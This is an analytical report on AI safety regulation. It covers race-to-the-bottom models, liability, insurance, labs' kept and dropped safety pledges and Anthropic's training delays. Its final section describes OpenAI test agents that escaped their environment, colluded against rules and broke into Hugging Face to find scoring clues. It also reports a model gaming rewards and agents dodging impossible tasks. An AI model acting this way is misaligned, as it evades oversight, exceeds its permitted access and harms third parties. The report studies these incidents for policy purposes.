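Opponents of regulation also suspect the labs of self-interest, but reach the opposite conclusion to Karpf's. The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued that established firms often benefit from regulation because new competitors find it harder to bear the cost. One example is the tobacco company Philip Morris, which lobbied for a law restricting the cigarette marketing that newcomers might have used to win customers. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) cites the same point from Zuckerberg, who told Congress in 2018 that Facebook had the resources to comply with more rules, but that compliance might be "harder for a smaller company getting started".

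The charge deserves to be taken seriously, but one of The American Conservative's examples works against it. The magazine notes that flying became cheaper and safer after the United States deregulated airlines in 1978. That reform removed controls on fares, routes and market entry, but the government kept certifying aircraft, so competition proved compatible with strict safety approval.

Lawmakers can also limit the duties to the largest developers. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* notes that the lab chiefs' own proposals cover only a small class of the most powerful models. For a company just above the $500 million revenue limit in Anthropic's June plan, compliance costs of $20 million a year would be about 4% of revenue. That might be unwelcome, but it would rarely drive such a company out of business. Lawmakers could add a test based on what models can do,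 to cover small labs with dangerous models.

Large firms can still shape the rules to suit themselves when small firms are exempt. If the law requires exactly the tests that Anthropic already runs, Anthropic has little to change while its rivals have to rebuild their procedures. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) suggests bringing governments and civil society into the process that sets the standards. This would help if the outsiders had enough expertise and money to argue with the labs' engineers.

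### What labs should do in the meantime

Most people who hold this view want labs to continue their internal safety work, but they reject the idea that doing it well exempts a lab from outside rules. Ramos calls Amodei's appeal a step in the right direction. The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* suggests making Amodei's and Altman's voluntary promises to admit evaluators a legal requirement, and using any slowdown to write standards.

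Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, fears in *Slippery slop* that voluntary measures will delay a law. She thinks Meta's self-regulation from around 2018 served mainly to keep the government from regulating it. A weak law could have the same effect. AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns against a federal statute that requires only basic disclosure and bars states from demanding more, because companies could carry on as before with the government's apparent approval.

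Labs would still have to share what they know, since legislators cannot write good rules without it. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the industry to write the rules. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, replied that by this reasoning Congress could never oversee medicine, energy or aircraft, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*. Lieu is right that legislators don't have to be engineers, but the agencies they create need to employ some.

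Khan argues that laws on defective products, negligence and unfair business practices already cover AI companies. She wants state and federal enforcers to use these laws now, without waiting for Congress, against companies and executives whose systems break into other people's computers.

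## Whether competition and liability reward safety

Khan and Zuckerberg both count on existing liability law to restrain labs, and Zuckerberg also counts on customers. Amodei thinks competition often makes labs less careful. Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about how much a lab gains by hurrying, how much hurrying raises the chance of an accident, and how much an accident would cost the lab.

### Two labs and one accident

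An invented example shows how these amounts interact. Two labs are about to release competing models, and each chooses full or short testing. If they choose alike, they split 100 units of profit evenly. If one tests less than the other, it reaches customers sooner and takes 20 units from its rival, so it earns 70 and the rival 30. Short testing raises the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 6%. An accident costs the lab that causes it 200 units, so the expected cost is 4 units with full testing and 12 with short testing. One lab's expected earnings are then:

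| | Rival tests fully | Rival tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests fully | 50 − 4 = 46 | 30 − 4 = 26 |
| Lab tests briefly | 70 − 12 = 58 | 50 − 12 = 38 |

The lab earns 12 units more by testing briefly, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both test briefly and earn 38 units each, although each would have earned 46 if both had tested fully.

Full testing becomes the better choice when an accident would lose a lab more than 500 units. Hurrying gains the lab 20 units but raises its risk of an accident by 4 percentage points, and 4% of 500 is 20. If an accident would lose it 600 units, a lab with a careful rival earns 38 units if it tests fully and 34 if it hurries. In these terms, Zuckerberg believes that labs already stand to lose more than 500 units, and Amodei believes that they often do not.

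Customers who value safety lower the threshold. Suppose that 8 of the 20 units stay with the slower lab because some buyers will wait for a better-tested model. A lab that rushes then gains only 12 units, and full testing pays off if an accident costs more than 300. If 12 units stay, the threshold falls to 200, the cost of the accident in the example. But buyers can reward full testing only if they can tell which lab did it.

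Bankruptcy weakens the incentive to test. A lab that owns 300 units can lose only 300, even if its accident does 5,000 units of damage. Its expected loss from hurrying is therefore 4 percent of 300, or 12, which is less than the 20 it gains, so no award of damages, however large, would make full testing more profitable. Courts that miss some cases have a similar effect. If victims win compensation only half the time, the damage has to exceed 1,000 units before a lab's expected loss exceeds its gain from hurrying.

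An accident at one lab can also hurt its rival, for instance by frightening customers away from AI in general. If each accident costs the other lab 100 units, two careful labs earn 44 each and two hasty labs earn 32 each. The labs now have more to gain from an agreement, but each still earns 12 units more by hurrying, because its own testing doesn't prevent its rival's accidents. In its October securities filing, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm.

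### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied a harsher contest, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

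A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*. If *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also accepts more danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when safety is *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero once *µ* reaches *en*. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous.

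The paper also works out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when each knows everyone's. With *µ* = 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

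The race is more dangerous when teams know their rivals' capabilities. A leader that can see a close runner-up cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows only its own capability cuts them when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be strong and so less likely to have cut precautions.

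If the finding about knowledge applied to AI labs, it would be a reason not to let them see one another's progress. But the teams in this model choose their precautions once, so they cannot slow down in response to a rival slowing down. The model also has no customers, courts or smaller accidents from which a team could learn, and in it, precautions only slow teams down and prevent disaster. Zuckerberg would reject that last assumption, since he thinks a better-aligned agent is a better product.

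### What changes when rivals can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival firms that react to each other, choosing at every moment how fast to develop their AI. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and a firm in the lead stops at some point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. So self-interested firms can restrain themselves without government intervention if they have enough to lose.

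The risk of disaster may have to be large before two firms do better by holding back than by racing. Suppose they start level with safety research, which advances at 60% of the top speed of development, and that profits grow by 50% a year when both firms race. Holding back is then better for the pair only if disasters occur at a rate of at least (1 − 0.6) × 50%, or 20% a year, which means roughly an 18% chance in the first year. These numbers are invented, but the formula is the paper's for a constant risk. It implies that the more profitable new capabilities are, the greater the risk must be to make firms hold back. Even then, one firm may be tempted to go ahead alone.

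Secrecy increases that temptation. When firms can develop an AI system privately before releasing it, a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. Information about rivals therefore improves safety in this model, although it reduces safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Real labs can respond to one another, so the newer result seems the better guide, at least where labs watch each other continuously.

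A firm's willingness to stop also depends on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can't start again, and each suspects the other may be a type that never stops. If they are suspicious enough, both race until disaster strikes. If they are moderately suspicious, somewhat faster detection can do harm at first, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Detection has to become quite fast before stopping is safe again.

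Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs developing AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

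In the model, a lab races partly to win the market and partly because it ignores the danger that its speed creates for its rivals. The contest for the market accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing if the danger at full speed is 75%, and for about 44% if it is 25%. Liability that made each lab count the harm it does to others would therefore leave much of the pressure to race in place.

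In this model, restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly. Forcing every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, without slowing down, lowers the 75% risk only to 53.6%. Halving the share of computing power that all labs use for capability research, from 50% to 25%, delays the end of the period by only about four months because computing power keeps growing. This suggests that Meta's pledge to limit research's share of its computing power may have little effect.

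Gan finds one way to slow the labs without a rule limiting their speed. If each lab immediately published every finding about capabilities, no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals would also read what they published. The largest gap in the model is that it leaves sales to customers out of the labs' payoffs, so it cannot be used to test Zuckerberg's claim that customers reward safety.

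All these models assume that firms calculate well, but people in a laboratory experiment fit that assumption less neatly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs. Each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

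Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They responded more to their rivals. If a player was level with a rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe nearly doubled when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who fell behind also took more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after the effects they had planned to test failed to appear, and a company with lawyers may behave differently from volunteers playing for small sums. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a harsher penalty always produces more care.

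### What customers reward

Businesses that use AI models have good reason to care about some kinds of safety. If a travel agency's chatbot gives wrong advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several such firms that buy access to the same AI model and compete with one another. Competition generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The company that supplies the model may spend too little, because it cannot charge its customers for everything they gain from a safer model.

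This is decent theoretical support for Zuckerberg on ordinary faults, though it applies more to the firms that use models than to the labs that build them. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that labs have less reason to prevent harm that appears late, is hard to trace, or falls on strangers.

Labs' experience with strict safeguards is less encouraging. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate research, and Amodei says competitors sometimes win business by advertising their more permissive models. He said this in a public reply to a critic, which thezvi reproduced in full. He is not a neutral source on his own company's sacrifices, but biologists do have an obvious reason to prefer a model that answers their questions.

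Monitoring may also drive customers away from a lab. Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists problems with Fable's data retention among the likely reasons, alongside unpopular models and a strong rival from OpenAI. Anthropic keeps that data to look for misuse, so some buyers seem to have disliked a safety measure. The evidence doesn't show how many left because of it.

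Customers also switch to newer models quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Freely downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months, and one Chinese developer charged half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A lab that spent four extra months testing a model could find a cheap or free equivalent already on the market. There is little evidence that customers reward safety beyond the analyst Patrick Moorhead's impression that buyers have begun to weigh security.

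When buyers can see a fault themselves, such as an agent booking the wrong hotel, they probably give a careful lab back a few of the 20 units it loses in the invented example. When the danger is to people other than the buyers, strict safeguards may increase the lab's loss.

### What courts can reach

Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that a negligence claim may fail because the developer could not have foreseen what an agent would do by itself. A developer can also point to the voluntary guidelines it followed as evidence that it was not reckless.

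If a user jailbroke the model by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, the developer may have a further defence, that the user, not the company, caused the harm. The developer would have to show who the user was and that the jailbreak happened, and perhaps also that its safeguards were good enough. That last requirement would give labs a reason to build good safeguards, so the defences do not work entirely against safety.

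Whether a victim can hold an AI lab liable depends heavily on the kind of harm. If an agent breaks into a company's computers, there are logs and a known victim, probably with a legal department. Someone who falls ill in an epidemic can hardly trace the germ to a conversation with a chatbot. Contracts can also limit liability. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes how companies that sell AI legal advice do this in their terms of service, much as Meta's terms make users responsible for Muse.

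Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it does. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies would be judgment-proof if a court ordered them to pay $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid, but most of the start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors being willing to give them more money after a disaster.

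That answer is already out of date for Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's account of the securities filing. That is more than six times the $20 billion. This strengthens Zuckerberg's case, since courts can now make at least one former start-up pay for a fairly large accident. But Anthropic has also promised at least $417 billion for chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak, so if it failed, victims might have to compete with its suppliers for its remaining money. And a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, the benchmark in Anthropic's policy, would do trillions of dollars of damage.

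Greater wealth doesn't necessarily make a lab more careful, either. If the accident's cost and the profit from hurrying both grow tenfold, the lab in the invented example still makes the same choice.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that courts act only after the harm, which may be irreversible. Some scholars would therefore let courts punish near misses, such as the summer's break-ins, so that a lab pays while it can still afford to. Thomas objects that legislators and judges would define near misses too slowly to keep up with AI. This objection seems weaker for break-ins, because the law already recognises unauthorised access to a computer, than for a model that hid its intentions during a test, because experts disagree about what such behaviour means.

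### What insurers will cover

Insurance could in principle fix the problem of the lab that cannot pay. Suppose a law required each lab in the invented example to insure itself for 1,000 units. Before adding its own costs and profit, an insurer that could see the testing would charge 20 units for the 2% risk with full testing and 60 for the 6% risk with rushed testing. The difference of 40 exceeds the 20 a lab earns by rushing, so full testing would be more profitable even for a lab that owned only 300 units. But if the insurer cannot see the testing, it has to charge careful and hasty labs the same, and an insured lab has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, a problem economists call moral hazard.

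Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, expects existing policies to pay for most of the small accidents seen so far, such as made-up facts or copyright claims. Few of these policies mention AI, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. In response, insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly, and some also sell new policies for it. *Acting with AI* (2026) mentions one such product from the insurer Munich Re. It also cites commentary on *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit against a chatbot company, suggesting that insurers may first handle such claims under traditional policies.

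Insurers offer almost no cover for catastrophes. Policies nearly always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payment for any one mistake. If the limit is $5 million per claim, the insurer pays at most that amount for a single data breach, even if 50 groups of victims sue. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, and most policies have far lower limits.

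Other dangerous industries have the same difficulty. According to Thomas, the pool of private insurers for American nuclear plants offers policies of only $500 million, less than many individual airliners are insured for, and the government provides a further layer. Insurers of computer systems took decades to make their customers safer, mostly by requiring familiar precautions such as prompt software updates. No equally familiar precautions exist yet against a model that deceives its testers.

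Trout's remedy is a law requiring the major developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from one specialised insurer that they own together. Such an insurer would have the money and motive to study frontier AI closely, and no lab could shop around for a laxer one. The idea is promising, though Trout's employer might benefit from it. It is also an industry-wide rule, so it does little to support the hope that the market will manage without one.

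### What the pressure has done so far

OpenAI is the clearest case of competition weakening safety work. In 2025 it cut the time it spent testing models before release, and Thomas blames the same competitive pressure that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Thomas gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how much testing OpenAI gave up. Better tools can also shorten testing, but a company under no pressure would have little reason to shorten its tests while its models were becoming more dangerous.

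After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped much of its development work for two weeks. Anthropic then paused some of its own training, becoming the second leading lab to announce such a step (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both companies were slowing some releases or offering new models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

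Accidents can therefore make labs more careful without a new law, which partly supports Zuckerberg. The break-ins did little economic damage, so embarrassment and fear of something worse probably mattered more than lawsuits. But both companies acted after the accident, and their pauses were short enough that they stayed at the frontier. A pause in training is also not evidence of how long OpenAI now tests a finished model.

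Anthropic had made a costlier choice earlier in the year. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited group of partners for defensive work. In the reply that thezvi reproduced, Amodei wrote that an immediate release would have been "much more economically rational". He thinks Anthropic probably gave up a good part of a several-month lead, and that many companies used the time to secure their systems.

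Anthropic's delay is good evidence that a lab can act against its short-term interest, but weaker evidence that the market rewards this, since Amodei himself counts the delay as a loss. Anthropic was also able to wait because it was ahead. A lab whose rivals already sold an equally capable model would have protected fewer people by holding back, and would have lost customers from the first day. thezvi accepts that Anthropic's safety choices were expensive but suspects that other legitimate considerations, some of them not visible to the public, forced several of them.

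### Six weeks and fourteen days

In November Anthropic slowed down again, this time as a precaution. It delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

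*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that over several months, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had begun to require tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models and was revising its training data and environments to improve alignment. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic says it will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January.

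Because of these transfers, the people who would have built the next model spent the delay protecting it. The delay also costs Anthropic less than an idle pause would, since better security protects the company's most valuable property from theft.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model in research that aims to make the next generation more capable. Staff may still use it for safety and security research once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The wait gives people time to study the model before it helps build its successor. Under the law Amodei wants, the responsible agency could extend the longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

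Lengthening the wait from two weeks to two months could stop each new model from helping to build the next. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If the company finished a frontier model every 48 days, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capability research for less than a third of that time, while a 60-day wait would end after the next model was finished. The actual intervals may be longer, because not every release advances the frontier and the wait runs from the end of training. Under either rule, researchers can keep using older models, so a wait postpones only the extra help that the new one would have given.

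Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warned investors in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that such measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow the frontier only if the whole industry does. On the same reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement, which the 14-day wait is meant to restrain. A month later the company announced a slowdown of its own, so it may have understated its willingness to act alone in the filing, though a six-week delay is short enough to be consistent with either account.

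Tech Trenches doubts that the delay deserves much credit. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see when pretraining starts, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough. Its products kept arriving on time, and its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. A stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, though it does suggest they did not expect it to cost much.

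The same critic still believes that something was postponed, because the S-1 had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there carries legal risk. Liability encourages accurate disclosure in this case, although it protects shareholders rather than the public. It gives less assurance about the 14-day wait. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and Amodei does not say in his essay that anyone will check which jobs use the new model during the wait or publish a record of them.

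## How well labs have kept their own promises

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's 14-day wait, so they have to judge whether to rely on it by how well labs kept earlier promises. The first large set dates from July 2023, when seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The companies promised, among other things, to have staff and outsiders test their models for serious dangers, to protect the weights of unreleased models, to label AI-generated sound and images, and to report what their models could and could not do. They intended to keep these promises until laws covered the same issues.

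### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for the answers in what each of the 16 companies had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question, agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%), and settled the rest with their colleagues. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vague about, for example, how much a company must do to "advance privacy".

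The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether any company had changed its conduct because of its promises.

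The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) cites this study as evidence that AI companies have kept voluntary commitments inconsistently. It identifies labelling as the best-kept commitment and the security of model weights as the worst-kept.

Companies averaged 92% on labelling, but half of them made no models that produce sound or images and got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of those eight helped run an industry body with a common technical standard for marking content, and a promise is easier to keep when the industry has already agreed on how to do it.

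Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, which is impossible given its individual company scores.) Some signatories barely develop models, so they had little to protect. Others may have had good defences but kept quiet about them, since a detailed description could help a thief and the White House had not asked for one. A zero therefore shows only that a company published no evidence of protecting its weights. But for each of the three measures in this category, at least one company did publish evidence, so companies didn't have to stay completely silent.

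### What the safety frameworks commit labs to

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve did so, and at least six did not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, compares the 12 documents with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each document on 65 criteria, from 0% for something the company never mentions to 100% for exemplary treatment. These scores measure how much a company has promised in writing, not how well it has kept its promises.

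Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best provision from any company on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting their rivals' best provisions. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Almost all of the 12 companies scored near zero on plans for finding dangers that nobody has listed yet. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Seven had no role for internal auditors, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The companies did better at explaining who decides whether to release a model and on what grounds, with ten scoring at least 50%.

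Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause, which makes it hard to judge later whether a company kept its word. The clearest breach in the study is by Musk's company xAI, which had promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. Grok 4 also exceeded the specific capability thresholds for cyberattacks in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published a month after the model, no longer contained those thresholds.

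The ranking has two weaknesses. The researchers assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before February 2026, when the company dropped its general promise to pause. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

### Grades from outside reviewers

The newest broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators from published documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France) failed. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control.

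The table puts the three assessments side by side for the companies that appear in at least two of them.

| Company | White House commitments met, on public evidence to 2024 | Strength of written safety framework | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
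| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave a point for adequate evidence that a company had taken a step towards a loosely worded promise, while SaferAI's researchers looked for the kind of detail that an airline or a nuclear operator would write down. The experts who gave the grades judged conduct and policy together, and each could decide how much weight to give an indicator.

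All three assessments depend mainly on what companies publish. A lab that carried out 27 of 30 promised measures but documented only 15 would score 50% on public evidence, while a lab that carried out 18 and documented them all would score 60%, despite doing less. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they may underrate companies that work well in private and overrate those that write good policies and ignore them. They argue that companies ought to publish these practices, which is reasonable, since the public cannot rely on safeguards it doesn't know about. The Future of Life Institute says it also has to assume that official reports are true.

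The index also measures some things that are not promises. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to ban superintelligence development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose credit for opposing such a ban without breaking a promise. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit the way it develops AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral had ignored repeated requests to answer the survey, so it is partly responsible for how little the reviewers knew.

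### Promises that cost something

The index's most serious finding about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the labs' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. The labs made these changes as the danger the pledges were meant to address came closer, though they can answer that they did so openly.

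Labs have kept other promises when it was inconvenient. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The three labs accepted the expense of extra security and monitoring without proof of danger, which is how a safety framework is supposed to work.

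Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to lift its limits on military use. The Future of Life Institute reports that when a journalist asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. But a company can't be sure that a customer is respecting its limits if it doesn't know how the customer is using its model.

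Anthropic took some of the most disruptive steps without having promised them. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Anthropic described these steps only in August, when it had good reason to want to look careful, but it had taken them before the summer's incidents put it under pressure.

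The promises labs kept mostly required them to give up some weeks, some staff or a customer. Four labs stopped promising to pause, and a long pause would have lost a lab its place at the frontier. This is roughly what one would expect if labs will make sacrifices for safety on their own but won't fall behind for it. xAI's missing model card doesn't fit the pattern, because publishing one would have required very little of the company.

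### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The index's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it tests its models broadly. Five weeks after their evidence cutoff of 3 June 2026, agents taking one of OpenAI's safety tests broke into another company's systems.

OpenAI tested how well several models, including a research model it never meant to release, could exploit software flaws. It ran the test in an enclosed environment and switched off many of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped the environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They appear to have been looking mainly for clues about how OpenAI would score the test.

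METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack. They were among roughly 1,200 agents that had been communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used AI tools to help examine about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

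METR did not investigate how OpenAI's staff responded, so the following account of the company's mistakes relies on what OpenAI itself reported. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not grasp the problem |
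| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | It took the service offline and closed the routes it knew about |
| 7 July | | It restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | It did not notice |
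| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | It had not yet connected its own tests with the attack |
| 19–21 July | A security alert at OpenAI exposed the agents' activity | It began stopping the tests, informed Hugging Face and published its role |

OpenAI could probably have prevented this with monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It already ran them on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the test. Unlike the filters against misuse, monitors do not hide what a model can do, so they would not have spoiled the test.

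OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable, because the company improved its monitors after the incident by teaching them what to look for. OpenAI also found that giving models the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack the test's infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, so customers were getting a much safer system than the company's own researchers were.

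Warnings also failed to reach the people who needed them. Staff who looked into the alert on 27 June understood that agents were passing messages to one another, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response in early July did not know this. They repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests without realising the agents were working together, and within about a day the agents were communicating again.

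The test encouraged bad behaviour. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those were impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had not trained its agents well enough to stop and report that a task could not be done, so many looked for other ways to get a passing score.

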